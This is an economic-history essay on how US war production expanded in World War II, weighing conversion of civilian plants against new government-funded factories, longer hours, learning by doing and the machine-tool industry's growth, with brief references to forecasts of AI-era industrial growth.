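Civilians lost mainly new capital and durable goods. Private fixed investment fell from $18.1 billion in 1941 to $6.1 billion in 1943, before adjusting for inflation, and no longer covered the wear on existing private capital. Consumer spending dipped in 1942 but then grew again. The government stopped production of cars in February 1942 and of refrigerators and other appliances during the war. Cars alone had used 18 percent of the country's steel and 80 percent of its rubber in 1939, according to *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field, 2018). Converting these industries to war production mattered more than its dollar value implies, because it freed the metals and metalworking plants needed to make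 weapons.

### More people and longer hours

The number of Americans in civilian jobs or in uniform rose by 17.4 million between 1940 and 1944. Unemployment fell by 7.5 million, and the other 10 million were new to the labour force. Many of the new civilian workers were women, teenagers and older people. Hours per worker rose by roughly 5 percent across the economy, and by more in the industries that made weapons. In a survey that Braun and McGrattan cite, the average working week lengthened from 41.7 hours in July 1941 to 47.9 in July 1944.

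These figures allow a rough split of the rise in military spending. The calculation gives labour a weight of three-quarters and capital a quarter, as Braun and McGrattan do, and treats a soldier as an average worker.

| Source of the rise in military spending, 1940 to 1944 | Share |
|---|---|
| More people at work or in uniform | 44% |
| Displaced civilian output | 21% |
| Longer hours per worker | 7% |
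| New business capital | 7% |
| Fuller use of existing plant, higher productivity and errors in the data | 21% |

Somewhat less than half of the first line came from the unemployed. The last line is what the other lines leave unexplained, so it includes any errors in the price data. The split covers the whole military effort, including the services of 11 million soldiers, but the sources of munitions alone were different.

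The best evidence for munitions is employment in the industries that made them, which grew from 4.4 million workers in September 1940 to 10.2 million three years later, while munitions output per worker rose 7.7-fold. Landon-Lane and Rockoff present this rise as labour productivity, but most of it must have come from converting civilian production to munitions. In 1940 most workers in these industries were still making civilian goods, so munitions output was worth only about $640 per worker that year, against $5,500 in 1943.

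If output per hour on munitions stayed the same and the working week lengthened by 15 percent, about 700,000 of the 4.4 million workers were making munitions in 1940. The other 3.7 million later switched to munitions, and 5.8 million more people joined them. If output per hour doubled, 3.1 million switched. Assuming that everyone in these industries was on war work by 1943, workers who changed products within them supplied 35 to 40 percent of the added munitions workforce. Some of the 5.8 million newcomers had also left civilian jobs elsewhere, but the figures don't show how many.

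### The plant that private accounts left out

New capital looks unimportant in the split above because business capital as a whole grew slowly. Manufacturing capital grew faster, but historians missed much of that growth for years because the government had paid for it. Private firms ran plants that the government owned, so the statistics for private industry included the plants' output but left their buildings and machines out of private capital. In 1969 the economist Robert Gordon argued that $45 billion of such investment, made between 1940 and 1965, was missing from the private accounts. Most of it dated from the war. Braun and McGrattan cite Gordon's estimate that including this investment raises the growth of manufacturing capital between 1940 and 1945 to 30 percent. They find that the capital stock fell during the war if it is left out.

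Field estimates from Gordon's data that government-owned plant was equal to 8 percent of private manufacturing capital in 1941, 27 percent in 1942, 41 percent in 1943 and 50 percent in 1944. By 1944 the government thus owned a third of all manufacturing capital. About 40 percent of manufacturing output went into munitions that year. If every dollar of capital had yielded the same output and all the government's plant had been used for munitions, that plant could have produced about five-sixths of them. This is an upper limit, because some of the plants made steel, aluminium and other materials that civilian industry also used. Even so, it is high enough that we can't assume converted factories made most munitions at the peak.

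The War Production Board's 1945 estimate puts the two sources closer together, with heavier use of existing facilities contributing nearly as much to the wartime rise in total industrial output as building new ones. Heavier use mattered most in 1940 and 1941, when plants left idle by the Depression resumed production. In the metal products industries, utilisation was nearly double its prewar level by the spring of 1943. New plants mattered more in 1943 and 1944 because they took time to build.

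Economists also disagree about how much capital the country had gained. The standard estimates assume normal wear, but many plants ran two or three shifts with few spare parts. Writing off another $10 billion in 1958 prices for heavy use would cut the growth of business capital between 1940 and 1945 from 20 percent to 15 percent. Much of the government's plant was also too specialised for much peacetime use, and private operators bought large amounts of it after the war for an average of 27 percent of its original cost. A shell-loading line, for example, could be highly productive in 1943 and still sell for little once demand for shells had fallen.

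### Did factories become more productive?

Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so any capital missing from the accounts makes productivity look higher. Counting only private capital, Braun and McGrattan estimate that productivity grew 4.0 percent a year between 1941 and 1944. Adding the government's plant lowers the estimate to 2.5 percent, and also allowing for longer running hours lowers it to 1.8 percent, slightly below the usual peacetime rate of about 2 percent. By their reckoning, extra plant and longer hours account for most of the apparent leap in American productivity.

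Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, finds that manufacturing productivity fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944. He is more confident in his figure for 1941 to 1948, a fall of 1.4 percent a year, because it compares two years in which factories mostly made civilian goods. He had earlier put that fall at only 0.55 percent. Almost all of the revision comes from including the government's plant, which raises his estimate of capital growth from 3.9 to 6.75 percent a year.

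Both sets of results can be roughly right, because Braun and McGrattan cover the whole economy. In Field's figures for 1941 to 1948, productivity rose in shops, railways and utilities, which had received little new capital during the war.

Manufacturing productivity could fall even as the labour needed to build each ship or aircraft dropped, because conversion to war production lowered productivity before practice raised it again. Costs could therefore decline for every weapon in production while the average factory remained less efficient than before the war. The economist Simon Kuznets estimated that war industries in the first half of 1943 were about 75 percent as efficient as comparable civilian industries had been in 1939. Field adds that shortages led firms to hoard materials and repeatedly interrupted production.

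Gordon disagrees. In a 2016 book he called the war an economic miracle, arguing that firms kept what they had learned from it. The available data can't settle part of this disagreement, because it depends on how to value new weapons. The B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the older B-24. If it was also three times as good, bomber output grew much faster than the number of aircraft, and measured productivity grew with it. Between September 1942 and September 1943, when conversion was well advanced, output per worker in the munitions industries rose 27 percent, but this accounted for only a small part of the surge.

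### The feasibility dispute of 1942

After Pearl Harbor, the armed services ordered weapons, and factories to make them, without a reliable check on whether the country had enough materials for both. The War Production Board let the Army and Navy place orders without its prior approval. Officials were supposed to rank contracts by urgency, but they gave so many the top rating, A-1, that it became a "hunting license," which let contractors look for materials but didn't guarantee they would get them. Officials had split A-1 into ten grades in late 1941, and they later added new ratings above it.

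Kuznets set out the problem in a memo in March 1942. He and Robert Nathan, who chaired the board's planning committee, argued that the military programme exceeded what the economy could deliver. They objected that excess orders would tie up materials as well as delay deliveries, since steel in a factory without machines or a hull without an engine is useless until the missing part arrives. Two military officers gave a similar warning that month, predicting that some plants would stand idle for lack of equipment or raw materials while others used scarce materials on weapons that could not be completed.

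The military resisted, but Tassava writes that Donald Nelson, head of the War Production Board, persuaded it late in 1942 to scale back its demands for the following year. Nelson argued that all-out production would damage the country's ability to keep producing after 1943.

Construction fell sharply after 1942 while weapons output kept rising. Government investment in industrial buildings for defence rose from $1.3 billion in 1941 to $3.4 billion in 1942, then fell to $1.9 billion in 1943 and $1.2 billion in 1944. Investment in bases and other military facilities halved in 1943. Equipping the new buildings took longer, so the stock of government-owned plant grew by about $15 billion, in 1958 prices, in both 1942 and 1943. Its growth halved in 1944.

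Factories and weapons competed for the same steel. Field describes builders holding up factory roofs with kiln-dried timber because they could not get structural steel. It is less certain that officials cut construction specifically to free steel for weapons. The timing fits, and the agreement to scale back probably contributed, but many of the plants the military needed were also finished by 1943. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) treats the further decline in construction in 1944 as evidence that the country had enough capacity.

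Weapons output peaked as the expansion of capital slowed. An economy trying to keep its capital doubling would instead have had to put a growing amount of steel and machinery into new factories, leaving less for weapons.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

Munitions output rose from about $30 billion in 1942 to nearly $60 billion in 1943. In an influential history published in 1951, Eliot Janeway credited the Controlled Materials Plan, which he said "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". The plan rationed steel, copper and aluminium. Seven agencies, including the War Department and the Navy, told the War Production Board how much they needed. The board gave each agency an allotment to divide among its main contractors, who passed numbered claims down through their subcontractors to the mills. Officials expected that an agency with less steel would also reduce its demands for labour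 and other materials, solving the problem Kuznets had identified.

Janeway relied on yearly totals, and the monthly figures don't support him. Officials announced the plan in November 1942, began a trial in April 1943 and made it compulsory in July, by which time munitions output had reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. In statistical tests, Landon-Lane and Rockoff find that total output began growing faster in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and kept growing at that pace until December 1943. Ammunition output did start growing faster in February 1943, but the trial had not yet begun.

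Steel, copper and aluminium were also becoming less scarce. In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 27 percent more carbon steel than the mills were expected to supply, yet they and their contractors left part of their allotments unused. Output peaked in June 1943 for copper, October 1943 for aluminium and March 1944 for steel, then declined in each case because customers ordered less.

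Unemployment predicts the growth of munitions output better than the plan does. Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare monthly growth in munitions output, from January 1942 to its peak, with the number of people unemployed the month before. Their equation implies growth of about 13 percent a month when 3.6 million people were out of work and about 1 percent when 900,000 were. The plan had no statistically detectable effect. Idle plant and unconverted factories were running out at the same time, and the equation explains only about a third of the variation, so this doesn't prove that idle workers set the pace. But it is what one would expect if the surge drew on finite reserves.

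Landon-Lane and Rockoff conclude that the plan was too little and too late to explain the success of American war production. They suggest that the slow start may simply have been the time it took to build plants and begin production. They compare what followed to the California gold rush, because the government offered high prices and paid for factories, and firms and workers responded quickly. They offer this comparison tentatively, and their evidence for it is weaker than their evidence against the plan. The War Production Board reported that by 1944 materials and facilities were no longer the main limits. Labor was the only really tight resource, and even there the shortage was mostly of particular skills in particular places.

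## American car, aircraft and synthetic rubber plants

The national totals combine industries that expanded in very different ways. Carmakers owned some of the largest mass-production plants in the world and could convert much of that capacity to war production. Aircraft makers had to build most of their factory space after 1939, and the United States had almost no synthetic rubber industry when the war began. Aircraft and rubber are therefore the best evidence that conversion does not explain all wartime growth.

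### What carmakers could reuse

In 1940 the American car industry employed about 516,000 people and sold 3.7 million cars. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, describes how the industry turned to war production. Conversion was easiest where a military product resembled a civilian one, and most jeeps and military trucks came from converted plants. Carmakers also used existing floor space to make tank and aircraft parts for other plants to assemble.

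Motor vehicles and their parts made up more than 70 percent of the munitions that carmakers delivered in 1940 and more than 56 percent in 1941, according to "Expansion of Aircraft Production", a chapter in the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Car plants needed little or no conversion to make these products, so the early growth of the industry's military output is weak evidence that they could switch to whatever the armed forces wanted.

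Small metalworking firms outside the car industry sometimes made a bigger change of product. A government broadcast, *Converting Industry* (1942), cited a maker of orange squeezers that switched to gauges and a maker of hair-waving machines that switched to superchargers, the pumps that force air into aircraft engines. General-purpose machines can cut and press metal for many products, at least in small quantities.

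Aircraft engines were much harder for carmakers to make. In the engineering paper *Conversion for War*, Geschelin (1942) compares the Allison aircraft engine with a Cadillac car engine. The Allison's connecting rod took 93 operations to make, compared with 25 for the Cadillac's. The Allison's crankshaft took 80 operations, compared with 62, and its cylinder block had 17 pieces instead of one. A factory equipped for 25 operations can't do 93 without adding machines or making far fewer rods. Wanek reports that to make aircraft engines, Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools, which are powered machines that cut and shape metal.

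Tank production required new buildings as well as new machines. William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who led industrial mobilisation before Pearl Harbor, had tank plants built from scratch because car plants had the wrong layout and he didn't yet want to cut car production. The government paid for the Detroit Tank Arsenal, and Chrysler ran it. Construction ran from September 1940 to April 1941, and the plant was in full operation by early 1942. It and a second new plant, run by General Motors' Fisher Body division, made 35,371 tanks, 40 percent of the country's wartime total.

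American tank output rose from 331 in 1940 to 29,497 in 1943, or 4.47-fold a year, which matches Epoch AI's figure. Forecasters who use this figure to predict how fast car plants could switch to making robots are relying on a surge in which two purpose-built plants played a very large part.

People and organisation were the easiest things for carmakers to carry over to war production. Their engineers had redesigned products and rearranged production lines every year for new car models, which was good practice for making weapons whose designs kept changing. Carmakers also brought their suppliers, and by July 1943 more than 22,000 companies in 43 states were working on the industry's defence contracts.

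### Machine tools and delays

Before Pearl Harbor, carmakers said 10 or 15 percent of their machine tools could be used to make weapons, while union leaders and the firms that built machine tools said 50 percent. In June 1942, about 66 percent of the car industry's machine tools were in use on war work.

The carmakers had clearly guessed too low. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, later told a Senate committee that they had supplied inaccurate figures, and the committee noted that they changed their position only once they could no longer make cars. Wanek finds no direct evidence that they misled the government deliberately. The comparison also makes the higher estimate look slightly more accurate than it was. The government had stopped car production after January 1942, which made tools available that might have stayed on civilian work, and the 66 percent may include tools bought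 since the estimates. The tools used for war work also may not have been well suited to it.

The equipment that carmakers could not use is harder to trace. Time's *Autos* reports an estimate that C. E. Wilson, the president of General Motors, gave at a press conference before the war in Europe ended. He said that by the following January the company would have only 17 percent of the machine tools it needed to make half as many cars as before the war. Wilson was trying to dampen hopes of a quick return to car production, so he had reason to give a low figure, and it doesn't separate scrapped tools from those stored, sold or rebuilt. But it suggests that the industry lost much of its ability to make cars when it converted to war production.

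Finishing a conversion on paper was also a long way from volume production. The Army Air Forces' history gives these averages:

| Change | Time to reach full production |
|---|---|
| Build a new aircraft assembly plant | 31 months, including 18 to the first acceptable aircraft |
| Switch a working aircraft plant to another type of aircraft | 28 months |
| Build a new aircraft engine plant | 23 months |
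| Convert a car engine factory to aircraft engines | about 23 months |
| Enlarge an aircraft plant already in production | about 21 months |

Converting an engine factory was no faster than building a new one, because making the special machinery took about as long as building the factory. According to the history, conversion was usually faster than new construction across all kinds of plant. The 28-month switch between aircraft types reduced output less than its length suggests, because the plant kept making the old type while it prepared for the new one.

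Carmakers also had commercial reasons to prefer new plants. Sales were the best since 1929, and no company would give up its place in the market by converting unless its competitors did the same. In October 1941 carmakers planned to do 62 percent of their defence work in new plants paid for by the government and 38 percent in converted ones. After Pearl Harbor they converted on a large scale, but the government also gave them more money for new plants than ever. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* reports that General Motors received $501 million for aircraft production between 1940 and 1945, more than any aircraft company. The car industry was therefore one of the main recipients of new capital, although forecasters treat it as the model of conversion.

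### The Reuther plan

In December 1940, Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers union proposed that carmakers build 500 fighter aircraft a day without reducing their normal output of cars. He said in a radio speech that the industry used only half of its maximum capacity over a year and could use the other half to make planes, and that many of its toolmakers were partly idle (Reuther, 1940, *Speeches; Aircraft Production*). He wanted companies to pool their machine tools under a board that included labour representatives.

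Reuther relied on longer running hours as much as on conversion, since he expected the same plants to keep making cars. He also expected them to need new equipment. A letter presenting the plan to the government, kept in *Reuther Plan; FDR Library and National Archives Files*, describes using existing facilities together with new dies and tools.

At 300 working days a year, the proposed 500 fighters a day would be 150,000 a year, while the whole country made about 96,000 military aircraft of all types in 1944, its best year. Carmakers called the plan technically unsound and disliked the idea of a union helping to run production. The Army Air Corps had already concluded that car factories lacked the space and clearances for aircraft assembly. The government dropped the plan by the end of January 1941.

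The official historians also object on military grounds. By late 1940 the armed forces were short of bombers, not fighters, and building one fighter model in such numbers would have taken resources from everything else. It would also have meant freezing a 1940 design that combat would soon have made obsolete. The figure of 500 a day got all the attention, although Reuther said the plan could be adapted to bombers in smaller numbers.

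Later events supported Reuther more than the carmakers on the narrower question of machine tools. They gave less support to the idea that the industry could add planes without giving up cars, because most of the conversion took place after car production had ended. The argument about speed continued long after the plan was no longer under consideration. In March 1942, Reuther and Wilson debated in front of reporters whether the industry had converted as quickly as it could, according to a press report in *Debate; Reuther Plan* (1942).

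### The growth of the aircraft industry

Before 1940, American aircraft makers worked largely by hand, and an order for fifty planes counted as large. The following comparison comes from "The Production Record", another chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. The doubling times are calculated from the multiples in that chapter.

| Measure | 1940 | 1944 | Multiple | Doubling time |
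|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft made | about 6,000 | more than 96,000 | 16 | 12 months |
| Weight of aircraft made (million pounds) | 24.6 | 1,101 | 45 | 9 months |
| Power of engines made (million horsepower) | 16 | 431 | 27 | 10 months |
| Workers, including subcontractors' | – | – | perhaps 16 | 12 months |
| Floor space, including subcontractors' | – | – | perhaps 12 | 13 months |

The number of aircraft understates the surge because the average plane became much heavier. Weight is a better measure of the work involved, though it doesn't reflect improvements in design.

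The main difference from the car industry is in the floor space. These figures cover airframe, engine, propeller and glider plants, in millions of square feet:

| Date | Airframes | Engines | Propellers and gliders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1939 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 9.5 |
| January 1940 | 9.6 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 13.1 |
| January 1941 | 17.9 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 25.5 |
| January 1943 | 77.5 | 31.8 | 7.7 | 117.1 |
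| December 1943 | 110.4 | 54.2 | 10.4 | 175.0 |
| December 1944 | 103.0 | 54.9 | 9.6 | 167.4 |

Between January 1940 and December 1943, the industry's floor space grew 13-fold, doubling about every 12 and a half months. One Chicago engine plant run by Chrysler's Dodge division had as much floor space as the country's entire aircraft engine industry had at the start of 1941. The workforce grew from perhaps 100,000 in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943, counting suppliers and subcontractors.

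Going by the official history's own figures, added floor space contributed more to the growth in aircraft output than new production techniques did, although the history concludes that techniques contributed most. Floor space grew 12-fold while the weight of aircraft made grew 45-fold, so output per square foot rose a little under fourfold. On a logarithmic scale, floor space accounts for 65 percent of the growth in output, and techniques, longer hours and extra machines per square foot share the other 35 percent. Floor space is a rough measure of capital, but it would have to be very misleading to reverse the result.

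The industry financed almost none of this expansion from its own earnings. Aircraft firms invested at first because Britain and France ordered planes and put up money for plant. By February 1941 the two countries had committed $123 million to extend American aircraft plants and speed up their production, and their orders had roughly quadrupled American capacity to make aircraft engines. The official historians think this early start brought the peak of American production forward by as much as a year. The American government then became the main investor, providing 89 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945.

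### Willow Run and the older plants

New assembly plants, most of them in the Middle West, produced more than 35 percent of the airframes, by weight, made between 1940 and 1944. Twelve prewar plants produced more than half, but only after their owners had greatly enlarged them. Most of the wartime growth therefore came from new buildings, even at firms that had been making aircraft for years.

Willow Run, near Ypsilanti in Michigan, is the best-known of the new plants. The government paid for it and Ford ran it. The aim was to make B-24 heavy bombers the way Ford made cars. Ford delivered its first bomber in September 1942 and 1,315 by the end of 1943. Progress was so slow that in September 1943 the officers in charge of Army aircraft procurement suggested that the government take over the plant. Ford delivered 5,476 more bombers in 1944 and the first half of 1945. Monthly deliveries peaked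 at 428 in August 1944, more than three and a half years after planning began. In 1944 Willow Run made more airframes by weight than any other American plant, about 8 percent of the national total.

Part of the delay came from applying mass production to a design that kept changing. Wanek reports that 372 changes to the B-24's initial design required 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling at Ford. Ford eventually made aircraft in batches, finishing a set number to the old design while it prepared the line for the new one.

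Converted plants mattered more for engines and parts than for whole aircraft. Packard made Rolls-Royce engines in an unused Detroit factory. Car companies made well over half of the country's aircraft engines from July 1940 to August 1945, but not all of these came from converted car factories, because Ford, Buick, Studebaker and Chevrolet built new plants for this work. Subcontractors made about 30 percent of airframe weight, and nearly all of that came from carmakers.

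Buildings soon stopped being the tightest limit. In December 1942, the new bomber plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were running at 20 percent of capacity or less because they had only just started. The five largest airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 at the end of 1943. One study cited in the official history counts the time needed to build up management among the main limits on the speed of expansion. This supports forecasters who expect AI managers to beat wartime growth rates, though better managers would also have needed special machinery sooner.

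### Learning by doing

Learning by doing is the gain in productivity that comes with practice. In January 1943 a B-17 bomber from Boeing's Seattle plant took 35,400 hours of labour, including subcontracted work. A year later it took 18,600. The labour needed for a P-47 fighter from Republic's Long Island plant fell from 22,200 hours to 9,100. Economists have often fitted learning curves to such figures, in which hours per aircraft fall as the number already built rises.

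These curves are hard to interpret because the government sent orders to the plants it expected to deliver. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, finds that production lines with more experience had already been more productive in the preceding year. A plant may therefore have built many aircraft because it was already efficient, but in a simple learning curve that efficiency would look like the result of practice.

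Ilzetzki used monthly reports that aircraft makers had to send to the Army Air Forces. They cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, and he treats each of the 204 combinations of plant and model as a separate production line. Each month, plants reported their shifts and the hours of direct labour in the last aircraft they delivered. Every quarter, they also reported the floor space in use. He could therefore measure output in aircraft instead of dollars, which avoids the problem of pricing military aircraft.

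To measure how extra demand affected a plant, he needed changes in orders that were unrelated to the plant's efficiency. He divided aircraft into six broad types, including bombers, fighters and transports, and predicted each line's output from that month's production at all other plants making the same type. Fighter orders rose, for example, because commanders decided in 1943 that bombers needed fighter escorts. He then compared changes in productivity across lines, after removing permanent differences between them and changes common to the whole industry. The results would be wrong if planners had chosen bombers over fighters because they expected bomber plants to improve faster, but according to wartime reports, combat needs drove these shifts.

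A 1 percent rise in demand raised output per hour of labour by about a third of a percent within a year. Total factor productivity rose by a similar amount. In plants that initially ran their equipment harder than the median plant, output per hour rose about 60 percent more than in the other plants, and total factor productivity rose about twice as much. The published version, Ilzetzki (2024), keeps this main finding.

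These plants had little room to add shifts, so they had more reason to find better methods. They subcontracted more work, did more to limit absenteeism, and seem to have adopted production lines sooner. An earlier abstract of the research, *Government purchases and plant level productivity*, reports that plants with slack used their capacity more fully, while plants without it became more productive. Plants that started at high utilisation were also older on average, but allowing for age doesn't remove the difference.

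Learning on this scale reduces the need for new capital but does not eliminate it. If the estimate held for large changes, a plant whose demand doubled would become about 26 percent more productive but would still need about 59 percent more labour and capital to fill the orders. The true gain may have been larger, because a comparison between plants leaves out anything that all of them learned at the same time.

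Longer hours don't explain the later part of the surge either. At the end of 1942, the median airframe plant ran its equipment for the equivalent of about 87 hours a week with a full first-shift crew, compared with about 60 in normal times, an increase of nearly 50 percent. But plants cut their running hours in 1943, while output was climbing fastest.

Added capital can also look like learning. If a shipyard installs more cranes and welding equipment, each ship takes fewer labour hours even if nobody becomes more skilled. Peter Thompson examined this in a 2001 study of the yards that built Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships whose falling labour hours had become a textbook case of learning by doing. According to Ilzetzki's summary, a large part of the growth in shipyard productivity came from capital deepening (more capital per worker). But in the aircraft data, allowing for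 investment in equipment hardly changes the estimates.

These gains are compatible with Field's estimate that manufacturing productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year between 1941 and 1945, because the first aircraft from each line took so many hours to build.

### Synthetic rubber

Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia in early 1942 cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber. There was very little civilian synthetic rubber production to convert, but a synthetic rubber industry then developed in about four years. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, output rises about 100-fold in three years.

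The main synthetic rubber produced during the war was made from the chemicals butadiene and styrene. Chemists at the German company IG Farben had developed this kind of rubber before the war, and Standard Oil of New Jersey had acquired the American rights to it. In December 1941 Standard Oil and the large American tyre companies agreed to share patents and research. The government paid for most of the new plants and hired rubber, oil and chemical companies to run them.

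The raw materials also came from older industries. Butadiene came partly from oil refineries and partly from alcohol, some of it made by whisky distilleries that had switched to industrial alcohol. Chemical companies made the styrene. Tyre factories could adapt their existing machines to the new rubber, so conversion helped at the start and end of the process, but the plants in between had to be new.

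Those plants needed pressure vessels, compressors, heat exchangers and valves, as did refineries making aviation petrol and shipyards building naval escorts. Synthetic rubber and aviation petrol also competed for some of the same refinery gases. The rubber programme could expand quickly only if officials gave it equipment that the other programmes also needed.

This dependence on older industries was common in wartime. *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker, 2025), another study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, argues that the country's existing industrial strength made the whole expansion possible. Where there were no plants for a munition, the government had experienced manufacturers build and staff them. Rubber's very high growth rate is weak evidence of how fast the oil, chemical and equipment industries behind it could have grown, because they were already large and rubber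 needed only part of what they made.

### Who made the equipment

Aircraft and rubber production both grew mainly through new plant, but almost all of that plant came from outside the two industries, as it did for the wartime shipyards. Some of the new rubber no doubt ended up on trucks that carried parts to rubber plants, but rubber is a very small part of what is needed to build another rubber plant.

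In 1944 the aircraft industry produced $16.7 billion worth of aircraft, so it took less than three months to match the $3.84 billion invested in its plants between 1940 and 1945. This comparison is misleading as a guide to how fast the industry could have doubled its plants, because bombers could not be turned into factories. Comparing the weight of a car factory with the weight of its cars has the same problem.

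Ford probably came closest to making its own capital equipment. Early in the mobilisation, Time's *Production Fact Fancy* noted that Ford's shops could make some of the machine tools that the engine maker Pratt & Whitney had to buy. Most aircraft firms had no such shops. In 1940 the aircraft industry bought more machine tools than the car industry for the first time.

Machinery and equipment took about 61 percent of the money spent on plant under the Army Air Forces, and machine tools were the largest single item. A finished building was of little use until its machine tools arrived. The Martin bomber plant at Omaha was supposed to be fully equipped by 1 January 1942, but it had only half its machine tools on that date.

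## Wartime machine tools, the machines that make machines

Of all the large wartime industries, machine tools came closest to self-reproduction, because a machine tool maker can use a lathe to make parts for another lathe, while an aircraft plant can't use bombers to build more bombers. American machine tool output doubled about once a year between 1939 and 1942, while the number of machine tools installed in the country's metalworking plants was growing at a rate that would double it in six or seven years.

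### What the machines do

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting edge to make round parts such as shafts. A milling machine feeds metal past a rotating cutter with many teeth to cut flat surfaces and slots. A grinder takes off the last thin layer with an abrasive wheel to bring a part to its exact size. *Machine-Tool Shortages* (Senate Select Committee on Small Business, 1952) reports more than 300 types of machine tool, priced from $500 to over $100,000. Some are presses and hammers, which shape metal without cutting it.

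A new lathe needs a straight bed, a round spindle, and accurate gears and screws, all of which its maker shapes on other machine tools. Errors in those machines can carry over into the new one, so worn machines are poorly suited to making new ones. During the Korean War, Time's *The Key to Rearmament* attributed slow deliveries partly to toolmakers having to make their own tools before they could supply anyone else.

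### Output and stock

The stock figures in this table come from *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2016) and cover machines installed in metalworking plants.

| Year | Output ($ million) | Machines installed in January |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | – | 1,048,000 |
| 1938 | 145 | – |
| 1939 | 200 | – |
| 1940 | 400–450 | 896,000–941,000 |
| 1941 | 750–840 | – |
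| 1942 | 1,540, including forming machines | – |
| 1943 | about 100 a month until June | – |
| 1945 | – | 1,518,000 |

The 1938 figure comes from *1941 mechanical engineering* (2013), a wartime text reposted on a blog. The low figures for 1939 to 1941 come from *Defense*, an official bulletin of the Office for Emergency Management. The higher figure for 1940 comes from the toolmakers' trade association, as reported in Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?*, and the higher figure for 1941 comes from Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*. Comparable yearly values for 1943 to 1945 are harder to find, but output was falling by then.

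The 1942 figure probably covers more kinds of machine than the earlier ones. Cutting machines normally make up about four-fifths of the total, which would put them at $1.23 billion in 1942. That is close to the average that Ristuccia and Tooze report from April 1942 to June 1943, $100 million a month, or $1.2 billion a year.

In December 1942 the War Production Board made a much higher claim, that output was fifteen times the 1939 level, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942). That would be $250 million a month. But in the same announcement the Board also reported unfilled orders of over $1 billion, or nine months' work, which implies output of a little over $110 million a month.

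From 1939 to 1942, yearly output of machine tools rose six- to eightfold, doubling every 12 to 14 months. Output is measured in current dollars, so any price rises make its growth look faster than it was. Between January 1940 and January 1945, the number of installed machines rose by 61 to 69 percent, a rate that would double it in 6.6 to 7.3 years. Measured by value at 1942 American prices, the stock would double in 5.6 years, because buyers chose more expensive types. By either measure, the stock took roughly five to seven times as long to double as output did.

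Part of the gap arises because the stock figures include 1944, when toolmakers were delivering less. But even if the whole increase was in place by the middle of 1943, the doubling time would be at least four and a half years. The larger reason is that output began so low. The machines American plants added during the war cost about $5,500 each on average. At that price, $200 million would buy 36,000 machines, or 4 percent of the 1940 stock, and output in 1942 would be about 220,000 cutting machines, or a quarter of that stock. Some machines were also exported. Britain took about a fifth of 1940 production, and Gropman notes that thousands of machine tools went to the Soviet Union.

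Some types of machine tool multiplied much faster than the total. The number of thread grinders, which finish precise screw threads, rose 7.75-fold in five years, doubling every 20 months. Honing and lapping machines, which give parts a very smooth finish, rose 6.7-fold. Ristuccia and Tooze call such types bottleneck tools, because weapons output could not have grown without them. Even in 1945 there were fewer than 6,000 thread grinders, so the rest of the industry could supply them without growing nearly as fast.

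### How toolmakers expanded

The industry's workforce grew from 43,000 to 110,000 between 1939 and 1941, while deliveries grew 4.2-fold, so the value delivered per worker rose by 64 percent. Longer hours probably explain about half of that rise. *Time* reported that all but a few of the 350 plants were working around the clock in 1940. In the related trade of machine tool accessories, Brown and Clark (1943) found in *Earnings in the Manufacture of Industrial Machinery, 1942 (Part 3)* that total hours worked had almost quadrupled while the number of employees tripled, so hours per worker rose by nearly a third.

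Toolmakers were slower to add buildings. According to Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy*, most of them resisted pressure to expand and wanted to ration their customers instead. They still added 30 percent to their floor space that year, but their backlog grew to about a year's work. They expanded more in later years. Warner & Swasey, a Cleveland lathe maker, made 80 machines a month in 1939, 300 in mid-1941 and 750 in mid-1943, by which time it was running a second plant.

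Firms outside the machine tool industry converted to making some of the tools, but only to a limited extent. A General Motors plant built planers, which cut long flat surfaces, from an established maker's designs, and makers of printing presses and hoists built other types. Subcontractors made a little over 20 percent of machine tools in early 1952, and an official told the Senate Select Committee on Small Business that this was a larger share than in 1942.

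Officials could also get more tools to weapons plants by diverting them from other customers. Time reported an order, effective 2 March 1941, that restricted deliveries and ended the supply of tools for new car models. Carmakers had normally been the machine tool industry's biggest customers, so this freed a good deal of output without raising production.

Pool orders dealt with toolmakers' fear of being left with unsold machines. The government ordered tools before weapons makers had asked for them, and the toolmakers then sold them to contractors as demand appeared. The government used these orders from 1941 and revived them on a large scale in the Korean War. Under one of the later contracts, General Motors' Fisher Body division was to build 757 large lathes designed by the toolmaker Bullard. If Bullard could not find buyers, it would store the lathes for the government and receive 82.5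 percent of the price.

That contract also suggests that bringing in an outsider was expensive. Fisher's first lathes would have sold for about $90,000 each, compared with about $38,000 for those Bullard made itself. The government cancelled the contract in February 1952, a few weeks before Fisher's first lathe was due, because the Air Force found that it no longer needed them. Critics alleged that Bullard had deliberately stalled to avoid creating a competitor, which Bullard denied.

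### How many tools went back to toolmakers

If machine tool makers had grown mainly by self-reproduction, they would have kept a large part of their output. No American figure for that share has turned up, but it might be possible to estimate one from the American Machinist surveys, which counted machines by industry.

British planners did record one. These are their estimates of how many machine tools the country would need each year, from the HyperWar Foundation's *Estimated Total Requirements of Machine Tools, 1942–45*:

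| Year | All users | Makers of machine tools and small tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 111,148 | 11,000 | 9.9% |
| 1943 | 97,731 | 4,000 | 4.1% |
| 1944 | 84,955 | 1,300 | 1.5% |
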